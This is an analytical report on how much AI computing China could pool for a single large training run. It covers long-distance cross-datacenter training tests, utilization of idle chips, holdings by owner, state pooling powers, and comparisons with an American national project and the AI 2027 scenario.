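In December 2025 China formally opened the Future Network Test Facility, a national research network also called the China Environment for Network Innovation. It covers 40 cities and has more than 55,000 kilometers of optical links, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). Gizmodo (2025) described it as a computing pool about 2,000 kilometers wide that let the country's top computing centers operate as one system.

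The original report, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, made the narrower claim that chips pooled across 2,000 kilometers can reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center with the same computing power. The network connects 40 cities, but the newspaper didn't report a training run that used all of them. It also gave no chip count for the 98 percent figure.

Liu Yunjie, who directs the project, said that a model with around 100 billion parameters needs more than 500,000 training iterations, each taking about 16 seconds on the network. The total is about 93 days. Liu said that without reserved capacity, competing traffic would add more than 20 seconds to every iteration. Neither newspaper named a model that anyone had trained this way.

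The closest published match is a test in an August 2025 white paper by Zhou and colleagues. Liu is affiliated with the same laboratory, and the distance and the 98 percent figure are the same. The researchers split a 101-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model into a pipeline across two data centers, in Qingyang and Hangzhou, connected by more than 2,000 kilometers of fiber. They used a total of 24 Nvidia H20s, equivalent to fewer than four H100s.

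| Setup | Seconds per iteration | Speed relative to one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, small batch | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, competing traffic on the link | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, reserved capacity | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, link limited to 0.4 gigabits per second | 185.3 | 33% |
| Two sites, sending while computing | 64.4 | 94% |
| One site, large batch | 210.4 | 100% |
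| Two sites, large batch | 214.8 | 98% |

The 98 percent figure was measured, but it depends on the large batch. Every iteration includes some waiting, and quadrupling the data per iteration made that wait a smaller share of the total time. The same test with a small batch lost 6 to 11 percent. The rows with competing traffic are more useful evidence for the new network, because reserving capacity almost eliminated a slowdown that had more than doubled the time per iteration.

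The test measured only speed, and the researchers didn't report a finished model. At 214.8 seconds each, 500,000 iterations would take 3.4 years, so Liu's figure of 16 seconds per iteration must come from a different setup or a projection. With the model and batch sizes in the white paper, reaching that speed would take roughly 90 to 320 H20s, which is still a very small system.

A pipeline between two sites also becomes harder to run as chips are added, because the traffic between the sites grows. The test model passes 4,096 numbers per token from layer to layer, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. The 24 chips processed about 8,100 tokens per second, so the link carried about half a gigabit per second in each direction. That explains why a limit of 0.4 gigabits per second slowed the job so much. If 10,000 H20s trained the same model at the same speed per chip, the traffic would be about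 220 gigabits per second, and with 100,000 it would be 2.2 terabits per second. In data parallelism, the size of each exchange depends on the size of the model and doesn't grow with the number of chips.

In its opening demonstration, the network moved 72 terabytes of telescope data in 1.6 hours, over a distance that Tom's Hardware put at 1,000 kilometers. The average speed was 100 gigabits per second, at which the 2-terabyte update in the earlier example would take 160 seconds. China Daily said the same transfer would take 699 days over the traditional internet, but that figure assumes a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. Liu and colleagues described similar capacity on the network's working routes, with 100-gigabit channels from Qingyang to 10 eastern cities.

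### Trials by telecom operators

All three of China's national telecom operators have tried training across data centers. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the trials began at tens of kilometers within one city, then grew to hundreds of kilometers between cities and more than 1,000 kilometers between regions. In another trial, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory worked with China Telecom and China Unicom to train on mixed chips at sites 1,500 kilometers apart.

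The white paper criticized the organizations involved for announcing many results but disclosing very few details. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, a later paper by China Telecom and Huawei researchers, describes a field test. The trials show that operators can carry training traffic over long distances. But without chip counts and a comparison with training at one site, an announced distance is weak evidence that the same link could support a run on tens of thousands of chips.

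### Is dispersion a soft cost or a binding limit?

Some researchers think engineering can reduce the disadvantages of splitting a run across sites. Liu and colleagues recommend that China join distant computing centers to make up for the weakness of its individual chips. The bandwidth arithmetic supports them. Chinese networks have already demonstrated links of 100 gigabits per second, and one such link could carry the merges for a trillion-parameter model if the sites used Google's schedule. Berg and Ho (2025) also noted in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study of a possible American national project, that a dispersed run avoids the power limits of a single site, where it is hard to bring in enough electricity.

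Zhou and colleagues call China's high-end computing scarce, mixed and scattered. It is scattered partly because local governments built AI computing centers around the country as public infrastructure. A run that joined many such sites would need software for each type of chip and reserved links to each one. The sites' internal network addresses can also conflict when different operators planned them separately.

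Those difficulties grow with the number of sites, while the benefit of each new site shrinks. A second campus can nearly double the size of a run, but a site with 1,000 H100e adds less than 1 percent to a run on 123,000. The small site needs nearly as much engineering work as a large one, because its chips also have to train a full copy of the model and exchange the same number of parameters.

Dispersion therefore mostly makes a run across a few large campuses less effective, but it is a hard limit on using the many small ones. The size of the loss for large campuses is uncertain because nobody has published a merged run with tens of thousands of chips per site. If merging on that scale damages the model, a developer could still train synchronously across neighboring campuses, which needs much more fiber but doesn't change how the model learns.

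### How many sites are worth joining?

A reasonable minimum size for a joined site is one that would add 10 percent to a run on the largest campus. The VNET campus holds about 123,000 H100e, so the minimum is about 12,000 H100e, or 16,000 Ascend 910Cs. All five sites that Epoch AI has measured are larger than that.

Several announced clusters are close to the line or below it, even though their chip counts sound large:

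- Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, switched on 60,000 AI processors in Zhengzhou, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). If they match the average chip from China's smaller makers, at about 0.17 H100e, they add up to 10,000 H100e. If they were as fast as Ascend 910Cs, they would equal about 46,000.
- A cluster in Shenzhen has a total capacity of 14,000 petaflops, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*. That is about 14,000 H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic and 7,000 if it refers to 8-bit.
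- Alibaba and China Telecom launched a site in Guangdong with 10,000 of Alibaba's own chips, Capital Brief reported. At the same average of 0.17 H100e, it would have under 2,000 H100e.

Nobody has published a full list of large Chinese sites, but the measured ones allow a rough estimate. Their sizes fall with rank approximately as follows:

site size ≈ 123,000 H100e ÷ rank^0.8

The formula gives 71,000 H100e for the second-largest site and 34,000 for the fifth, compared with measured values of 81,000 and 32,000. If the pattern continues, the 18th-largest site would have about 12,000. The 18 largest sites together would have roughly 550,000, or 22 percent of the in-country stock.

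The true number of sites above the minimum could be higher, because Epoch AI has probably missed some large sites in China. The five measured sites leave about 2.2 million H100e unaccounted for. If half of those chips are at sites averaging 30,000 H100e, another 36 sites would be above the minimum. A range of about 10 to 40 sites, with 20 as a central guess, fits the evidence.

A run wouldn't need all 20 sites. In the 18-site estimate, the five largest sites hold about 60 percent of the computing power, and each of the others would add 5 percent or less to the total. Using all 20 would also go beyond Google's tests, which used at most 16 groups of chips. A run could have more groups than sites, because buildings with separate networks on one campus could each train their own copy of the model.

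## How much is already committed to users and experiments?

ChinaTalk estimates that serving users, running experiments and training models takes about 560,000 H100e in China, a little over a fifth of the in-country stock. The figure is now probably much higher, because usage multiplied during 2026. Many Chinese chips are idle, but most of them are weak or scattered, and chips suited to a very large run are scarce. A developer that wanted more good chips for one run could probably get the most by taking them from its own research.

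### From users to chips

If chips that serve users work 55 percent of the time, ChinaTalk's figure of 237,000 H100e running inference corresponds to about 431,000 H100e installed. The rest of the time, the chips sit idle overnight, wait for data or are kept free for sudden peaks in demand. The table breaks down both figures by use, with rounding.

| Use | H100e running | H100e installed |
|---|---|---|
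| Business customers | 50,000 | 91,000 |
| Surveillance, military and industrial systems | 45,000 | 82,000 |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 55,000 |
| Casual chatbot users | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users and video generation | 111,000 | 202,000 |
| Total | 237,000 | 431,000 |

Casual users hardly matter. About 300 million people who send a few short queries a day need only 1,000 H100e between them.

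The figure for business customers comes from American data. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organizations had each used more than 1 trillion tokens in a year and about 9,000 had used more than 10 billion. Together they used at least 290 trillion tokens, which would take 41,000 H100e running all year at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. ChinaTalk added a guess for OpenAI's rivals and put Chinese business use at 40 percent of the American total.

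The rate used to convert tokens to chips is the weakest part of this step. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article noted that China's official total was 140 trillion tokens a day, which at ChinaTalk's rate would need 7.3 million H100e, about three times the whole stock. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that it had served 776 billion tokens in a day on an average of about 1,800 H800s. That is 18 million tokens per chip-hour, 22 times ChinaTalk's rate, because most of the tokens were text that the model only had to read, and much of that came from a cache. At DeepSeek's rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would keep about 330,000 H100s busy. ChinaTalk's total was therefore the right order of magnitude for the spring, though its rate was far off.

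The 55 percent is the midpoint of a 40 to 70 percent range that ChinaTalk drew from conversations and other analysts. That range would put the installed total between 339,000 and 593,000.

Training needed a different method, because it comes in bursts. ChinaTalk started from the 2.8 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added half again for likely underreporting. It then estimated how many runs and failed experiments five large companies, ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-linked bodies carry out, and added video, image and self-driving models. The result was 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 70 times the adjusted figure for V3. If training clusters work four months a year at 80 percent, each chip supplies 2,336 hours:

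298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

The four-month figure is hard to defend. Clusters that trained for eight months could do the same work with half the chips, and labs normally fill the gaps between big runs with experiments. The figure of 298 million hours is also doubtful, and the accounts of two Chinese companies, discussed below, suggest it is too low.

### Usage since the spring

TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports the 140 trillion figure for March 2026. By June the daily total had passed 500 trillion, TechNode reported in August. At DeepSeek's 2025 rate of tokens per chip, that volume would occupy about 1.2 million H100s, nearly half the stock in China.

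This is probably too high. Tokens rose 3.6-fold in three months while official computing capacity rose 16 percent, so the average token must have come to need much less computing, unless much idle capacity was put to use or officials began counting more services. Agents produce many tokens that need little computing, because they reread the same material at every step of a task. Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살* (2026) also reported that DeepSeek had cut the price of its V4-Pro model to a quarter. Even so, the load was near 237,000 H100e in March and has very likely grown well beyond that since.

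### Idle chips and empty racks

ChinaTalk's 558,000 H100e leaves about 1.9 million of the 2.5 million to be explained by chips in transit, in reserve or waiting between runs.

The delay between sale and operation explains little of the gap between the chips China has and the work ChinaTalk counted, because the working figure of 2.5 million already leaves out the Huawei chips that customers are still installing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts this delay at one or two quarters, which means that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide were operating at the end of 2025. Waiting between runs also explains little, since the 128,000 in the training pool already allows for eight idle months a year. So either China's chips do much more work than ChinaTalk counted, or a great many of them are idle.

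More than 60 percent of China's AI computing lies idle, according to Guo Jin's *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026). The figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports CAICT's finding that AI computing centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8 percent.

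The statistic covers only a small part of China's chip stock. One chip running all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion is a year's output from about 434,000 chips, and China had nearly five million. An earlier count, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, was 1.7 billion card-hours for the first half of 2024, with about a third in use. That is half a year's output from 390,000 chips, so the number covered barely grew while the national stock grew quickly. The figures probably describe centers that sell computing to outside customers, and the internet companies' own clusters are largely missing.

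"Utilization" also has several meanings. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) distinguishes five, among them the share of racks that hold equipment, the load on each chip, and the share of training time that failures and waiting don't consume. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, quoted in *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), put average GPU utilization in China's AI computing centers below 30 percent and explained it as a product of two factors:

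0.6 (how fast the chips run) × 0.5 (how fully their owners load them) = 0.3

Only the second factor represents spare capacity. The first resembles training efficiency, which the formula for run size already includes, so subtracting 70 percent from the stock would count the first factor twice.

Low rack use can mean that the racks are empty, so they have no idle chips for a training run to borrow. Huxiu describes a park in western China where a new hall for 100,000 domestic chips has filled less than 20 percent of its racks.

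Most of the idle chips are poorly suited to a large training run. Guo Jin found that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run near full capacity and have already sold their planned expansions, while most centers with chips from smaller Chinese brands sit idle. Some high-end cards still sell for 70 percent of their original price after five years. At the end of 2025, the smaller makers' chips totaled about 204,000 H100e, spread over 1.2 million chips of many designs. Even if every one were available, they would add 8 percent to a run that could use them all.

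Many idle centers are also too small to pre-train a large model. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) concluded that pre-training one needs a high-end cluster of 10,000 cards, and that smaller centers suit fine-tuning and inference. According to Gao, China had 42 clusters of that size among some 500 centers at the end of 2025. In 2024 An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, warned that some of the clusters advertised at that size were "fake", with cards spread over several sites, or "pseudo", with cards in one building but split among separate jobs.

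One piece of evidence against this picture is Guo Jin's report that server utilization is only 25 to 40 percent even in centers with 10,000 cards or more. If that holds for centers with good chips, several hundred thousand H100e of useful capacity could be unused. But Guo doesn't say which chips these centers hold or whether the figure reflects slow running as well as idle time, and the figure fits badly with the finding that Nvidia and Ascend centers are full.

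### A shortage at the same time

The owners of good chips describe a shortage. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors that almost no card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that customers had bought up the 910C, which makes up the country's largest single pool of chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded what it could make. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (Economic Daily, 2026) reported that one leading model company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had nearly reached the limit of its computing power.

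Exports are good evidence because Huawei has strong reason to want foreign customers and wouldn't have to turn them away if its chips lay unused across China.

Some computing centers sit idle despite the shortage because the people who built them were not the people who needed them. Huxiu explains that local governments judge projects by investment, racks and rated computing power, while AI companies care about the cost of each hour of useful work. Many local projects had no customer in mind when construction began, and some lacked the staff to run the machines. Economic Daily describes a center that was underused until the chip maker's engineers tuned it. Utilization then rose above 80 percent.

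Distance adds to the mismatch. By Guo Jin's figures, western China has 33 percent of the country's AI computing but 11 percent of the demand, and some western centers have delays of up to 100 milliseconds to Shanghai, too long for services that must respond at once. That delay doesn't matter for a training run, which has no users waiting for answers. Good chips that sit idle only because they are far from customers would be among the easiest to use for a run. Their number is unknown, and the western sites with the best hardware, such as those in Inner Mongolia, have attracted the big technology companies.

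### How a lab divides its own chips

Companies that build AI models use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. They test ideas at small scale, generate training data, and train models they never release.

The best evidence for Chinese companies comes from two that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study, compared those sums with the estimated cost of the models the companies released. They matched each spending period with releases one quarter later, because a company pays for the computing months before a model appears. They calculated the cost of each run from its size:

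cost = run size ÷ (peak speed × training efficiency × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For pre-training, they assumed an efficiency of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 25 percent efficiency, a run of 1e25 FLOP would take about 11 million H800-hours, which would cost $22 million at $2 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to show how uncertain the result is.

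| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. "Final run" includes post-training, so pre-training alone accounted for less. These shares are based on spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs' share of the computation was higher.

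The percentages are shares of a year's spending and don't show how many chips a run used at a time. If Z.ai had done all its final runs within three months, they would have used about half of its research chips during that time. MiniMax's would have used about 90 percent of its own. Both companies released several models over the year, so probably no single run came close to those shares. A six-month run using all of Z.ai's research computing would have been about four times as large as its final runs for the year combined. For MiniMax, such a run would have been a little over twice as large.

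The same accounts suggest that ChinaTalk's estimate of the training pool is too low. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the two companies' $357 million would buy 119 to 238 million chip-hours, or 40 to 80 percent of the 298 million that ChinaTalk allowed for all of China. ByteDance and Alibaba are far larger than either company. Some of the rented chips may be abroad, but the national training pool is still probably well above 128,000 H100e.

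### What could stop for three to six months?

Research is the most promising source of chips because labs tend to do it on the Nvidia hardware that a large run needs. But pausing it would delay a lab's new models. Feng Wen, an architect at MiniMax, said that developers now have to release a new model every four to six weeks, compared with every three months in late 2025 (IT之家, *中国日均词元调用量突破500万亿*, 2026). At that rate, a lab would miss at least two releases in a three-month pause and four to six in a six-month pause. It would also finish its giant run with few tested ideas for the next one. And it would still have to do the experiments that settle the giant run's design before starting it.

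Suspending a chatbot would cost a company little revenue. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that text assistants earn Chinese companies little at home, though video generation does make money and a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. The larger loss would be users, who can switch to a rival's free chatbot in a minute. A company would more likely limit its service than close it, by pausing new sign-ups, answering more slowly or switching free users to a smaller model.

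Companies that rent out computing have less freedom to reassign their chips. Internet companies have signed long-term contracts to lock in supply, and customers have reserved 70 to 80 percent of the capacity at the leading data center projects in advance. Withdrawing those chips would break contracts and disable customers' products, so an owner would do better to wait for the contracts to expire, which could take longer than the training run. A developer that holds such a contract can move its rented chips from serving users to training without asking anyone, provided the chips share a suitable network.

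Recommendation systems choose the videos and products shown on apps like Douyin and Taobao, and they support the advertising and sales that pay for everything else. ChinaTalk's figure of 30,000 H100e for these systems looks low compared with Meta's use. Recommendation took roughly half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, and Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of that year. ChinaTalk noted that many of the Chinese systems run on specialized chips, which would be of no use for pre-training. Stopping these systems would therefore cost a company more than any other suspension and might free few suitable chips.

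A private developer couldn't use the chips used for surveillance, military and industrial work, however many there are, because only the state could suspend that work.

A training run can use some of these chips even if they are free for only part of the day. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it moved some of its serving machines to research and training at night, when fewer people were using its models. A synchronous run would gain little from chips that return to serving users every morning, but those chips can generate reinforcement-learning attempts or synthetic data.

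### Why freeing an H20 gains little

Chips that a company bought for inference may contribute very little to a training run. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. Adding 10,000 H100e to a training run would take about 67,000 H20s, which could otherwise serve as many people as 67,000 H100s. If H20s ran all the inference in ChinaTalk's estimate, with one H20 doing the work of one H100, it would occupy 431,000 of them, and shutting down every AI service in China would free only 65,000 H100e.

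A company that still serves users on H100s or H800s can move that work to H20s and use the faster chips for the training run. China has about 1.5 million H20s, which left room for this in the spring, but the volume of tokens served may have used up much of that room by June.

The Ascend 910C falls between the two. DeepSeek's researchers found that it reaches about 60 percent of an H100's speed in inference, according to an interview translated in ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*. Its rated arithmetic speed is about 77 percent of the H100's, so on paper, withdrawing one from service frees much more training capacity than withdrawing an H20. Customers have already bought all the 910Cs that Huawei can supply, so getting more of them for a training run would mean taking them from other work.

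## Who controls the chips, and could the state pool them?

Most of the chips a very large run would need belong to someone other than the developer. ByteDance is probably the largest single owner, with about 12 percent of the AI chips in China. The Chinese state has the means to pool chips for one project, but so far it has mainly used its influence to spread computing across the economy and steer buyers away from Nvidia.

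### Holdings by owner

Nobody has published a breakdown of China's AI chip stock by owner. Epoch AI treats all mainland buyers as a single customer, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates individual developers' chip use, covers only American companies so far. The table combines partial evidence, and many of its entries are lower or upper bounds.

| Owner | H100e in mainland China | Basis |
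|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 125,000 to 500,000 | One campus it may use (low end), a share of the big internet companies' total (high end) |
| Huawei | At least 134,000 | Satellite estimates for Horinger and Wuhu |
| Alibaba | At least 32,000 | Satellite estimate for Zhangbei |
| Baidu | Up to 26,000, plus Nvidia chips | Everything its chip unit has made |
| Tencent | Unknown | |
| China Telecom | Up to 119,000 | Capacity that its scheduling platform manages |
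| China Mobile | 60,000 to 120,000 | AI computing revenue divided by rental prices |
| Centers that sell computing, many of them local-government projects | About 160,000 | Official card-hours, at the average speed of a Chinese chip |
| DeepSeek | 8,000 to 12,000, plus Nvidia chips | Leaked allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips |

Alibaba's figure would rise to about 100,000 if the company had kept every chip that its T-Head unit has made. The start-ups that disclose their spending are small. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, Z.ai's research budget would rent 8,000 to 16,000 H100-class chips for a full year, and some of those may be abroad. AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Why America Wins* put DeepSeek's share of the world's AI computing at barely 1 percent. That would have been about 100,000 H100e at the time, far more than DeepSeek's disclosures suggest.

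The operators' figures are less precise. China Telecom's platform manages more than 118 EFLOPS, according to China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026), but some of those machines belong to other providers. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan, about $790 million, from AI computing in the first half of 2026, China News Service reported. If all of that was rent for H100-class chips at the same prices, customers were using 60,000 to 120,000 of them around the clock. Allowing for overlap between the operators' machines and the computing centers in the next row, companies and local governments under state control probably hold around 300,000 H100e, about as much as ByteDance.

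The low end of the estimate for ByteDance is the VNET campus in Ulanqab, which has about 123,000 H100e and which Epoch AI speculates that ByteDance uses. The high end is based on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which put the combined share of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at 9 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2024. The AI Futures Project, for which Dean wrote the forecast, put all of China at about 15 percent. The four companies would therefore have about 60 percent of China's total, or 1.5 million H100e today. If ByteDance had a third of that, it would hold 500,000.

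That estimate is probably too high. Dean thought many smuggled chips went to other Chinese buyers, and Huawei now also supplies telecom operators and local centers. A working figure of 300,000 H100e, or 12 percent of the stock, lies between the low and high estimates.

ByteDance is the Chinese company most likely to control the most AI chips. It bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, three people with direct knowledge told The Information, a technology news site. It also planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, about half of it on advanced chips, according to City AM's *TikTok owner eyes $23bn AI spend amid Nvidia chip uncertainty* (2025). At $25,000 per H100e, that half would buy about 460,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's output for the year. Much of the money must therefore go to data centers abroad, or to chips that cost more than $25,000 per H100e.

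### What ownership blocks in practice

A Chinese lab could in principle rent its rivals' clusters, but several things make this hard once a run needs chips from more than one large owner.

Cloud companies keep their customers in separate networks with separate access rights, which protects each customer's data. To join their clusters, two cloud companies would have to open connections that their security teams work to keep closed, and agree on who schedules the job and who fixes failures. Owners have also promised much of their good capacity to customers, sometimes for years.

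Rivalry is another obstacle to pooling chips, and money doesn't easily remove it. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all sell their own models. Whoever operates a cluster may be able to copy the training code, data and finished parameters, so a lab that trained on a competitor's cluster would have to trust that competitor with its most valuable property. The cluster's owner would also be helping a rival build a better model.

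Holders of smuggled chips, which make up about a quarter of the stock, have a reason not to disclose them, because the United States can prosecute the suppliers and sanction the buyers. A state project that kept a list of its hardware would create evidence that American investigators could use.

These chips may now be easier to find. Large Chinese technology companies are increasingly buying Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, directly rather than through intermediaries, according to a Chinese press report in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). If so, smuggled chips are becoming concentrated among fewer owners, which would help a training run by one owner as much as one by the state.

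### Offshore compute

Chinese firms use roughly a million H100e abroad, and these would be the hardest chips for the state to pool. Beijing can give orders to ByteDance, but not to Oracle, ByteDance's partner in Johor, or to the Japanese provider that gives Tencent access to Blackwells. Those companies must obey their own governments and American export law, which applies to American chips anywhere. If a Chinese customer turned a commercial cluster over to a state project, the provider could end the contract, or Washington could force it to. The training run would then stop, with the partly trained model still on foreign machines.

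On May 31, 2026, the US extended its chip licensing requirement to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is located, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing. As Wing describes it, the change applies to new purchases, so it appears not to cover chips already installed abroad or chips that foreign companies own and rent out. ChinaTalk has argued for also requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

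Chinese law is also an obstacle. A reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed out that China restricts the export of its users' data, which may do more than distance to keep some training in China.

A state pool without the foreign sites would lose much of the best hardware that Chinese labs now use. Graylin and colleagues, reporting on conversations at China's main AI conference, concluded that the most advanced Chinese training still relies largely on Blackwell-class hardware accessed through foreign partners.

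The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are an exception, because Beijing decides whether they enter the mainland.

### What the state has already done

Beijing has spent several years building the parts of a national computing system. The East Data, West Computing program, which began in 2022, directs data centers toward regions with cheap land and electricity and created the eight national hubs. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials announced a plan to connect the country's computing in a single grid, which users would draw on as they do electricity. The plan is expected to take decades.

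Parts of a national system for pooling computing power already work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has set up coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power and approved 17 regional nodes for connecting computing centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). More than 70 dedicated transmission channels are also in place, the article reports. The ministry therefore has a running total, which *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) put at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September. That converts to 2.6 million H100e, close to the working figure of 2.5 million. It is unclear whether the monitoring covers smuggled chips or the clusters that internet companies keep for themselves.

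The operators run platforms that send jobs to whatever machines are free. China Unicom's platform works with 30 kinds of domestic chip, and the company says it can train a model on mixed chips at several sites. But these platforms mostly place separate jobs on separate machines.

The state has been much more forceful about which chips companies use. Regulators blocked ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, leaving the company with chips it couldn't use, two employees told The Information. Officials also discouraged purchases of the H200, according to Reuters reporting in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Chinese suppliers took 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025, against Nvidia's 55 percent. The restrictions are good evidence that Beijing can override its largest companies' preferences when it cares about the outcome. ByteDance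 may also have good training chips sitting idle because of a rule that regulators could lift.

It is harder to tell who controls the supply of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been "allocated" its 16,000 Huawei chips, which suggests rationing but doesn't show whether Huawei or a ministry decides who gets them. The government has also invested in DeepSeek, though according to ETO's summary of the deal, Liang kept full voting control.

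### Steering new chips or seizing installed ones

As far as outsiders know, Beijing has not ordered companies to give up chips for a common training run. Two laws might allow it, though a peacetime training run that lasts months fits neither well. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property after declaring a mobilization. The Civil Code allows requisition for urgent needs such as disaster relief and epidemic control, provided the state returns the property and pays compensation. Informal pressure would be quicker, and regulators have already used it successfully with Nvidia chips.

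Seizing installed chips would in theory give the state the most computing power, but those chips are spread across many owners' buildings, wired for other jobs, and serving customers who would notice at once.

Steering new chips to the project avoids most of this. The project would get one type of chip, at one site, on a network designed for the job, and no existing service would stop. But other buyers would go without, and Huawei's 910C has already sold out.

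The amounts can be estimated from Huawei's expected production for 2026. Without the 950PR, which it designed for inference, Huawei's chips come to about 490,000 H100e:

430,000 Ascend 910Cs × 0.77 + 320,000 Ascend 950DTs × 0.5 ≈ 490,000 H100e

If the state directed 80 percent of these to one project, a full year's output would supply about 390,000 H100e, three times the capacity of the largest measured campus and about 15 percent of the in-country stock. The project would have to wait for the chips, and the 950DTs are only beginning to arrive.

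The Hong Kong chips would be faster to pool. If there really are 600,000 H200s and Beijing let them all in for one project, they would form a uniform pool about five times the size of the largest campus, with mature software and without taking chips from existing users. The companies that bought them would object, but the government would only have to attach a condition to an import license.

In a milder form of pooling, each owner would keep its chips and the state would divide up the work. One company's best campus would pre-train the model while other companies took over that company's other work. This would avoid most of the engineering.

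### What an American project could gather

Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government pooled the private sector's computing power and spent about 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion a year, the same share as the Apollo program at its peak. They estimated that such a project could have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, which would need 7.4 gigawatts, and complete a 2e29 FLOP run in 100 days. Their estimate uses the H100's 8-bit speed. At its 16-bit speed and the same 40 percent efficiency, the run would be about 9e28 FLOP.

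Most of the increase comes from buying new chips. Consolidation alone, with no extra money, would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing. In theory, the gain would be larger in China. If ByteDance, the largest owner, holds 12 percent of the stock, pooling all of it would provide about eight times as much computing as ByteDance has. But the Chinese project would use a mixture of old and new chips from hundreds of sites, while the American one would consist largely of new Nvidia chips.

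China could not copy those purchases, because chip supply, not money, limits a Chinese project. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centers that would run mostly on Chinese chips. Half of that would buy about 6 million H100e at $25,000 each, nearly seven years of production at Huawei's 2026 rate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

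Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support and did not predict that such a project would happen. They also warned that developers need time for test runs at increasing scale before attempting a much larger training run. A government order could not remove the need for these tests in either country.

### The pooling in "AI 2027"

The best-known account of Chinese pooling is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. It imagines that China's leader begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. In the scenario, the leading labs gradually merge around a fictional company called DeepCent. The merged group uses almost half of the country's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By early 2027 the zone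 holds 2 million H100e, about 40 percent of the national stock.

The "almost half" is a total across several data centers, not the size of one training run. According to the scenario's footnotes, the companies at first share only ideas. By the end of the year they divide tasks between their data centers, with a pre-training run at one campus and synthetic data or experiments at others. The scenario excludes the rest because recommendation systems and similar services need it, and because much of it is scattered among small clusters.

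The scenario put China's stock at 3 million H100e in mid-2026, compared with an official figure of 2.2 million. Its estimate of annual growth was closer, at 1.5 million H100e compared with 1.4 million in the official series. But its estimates relied on counting each smuggled GB300 as 7.5 H100e, about three times the usual conversion, and on projecting 2 million Ascend 910Cs, far more than Huawei has made.

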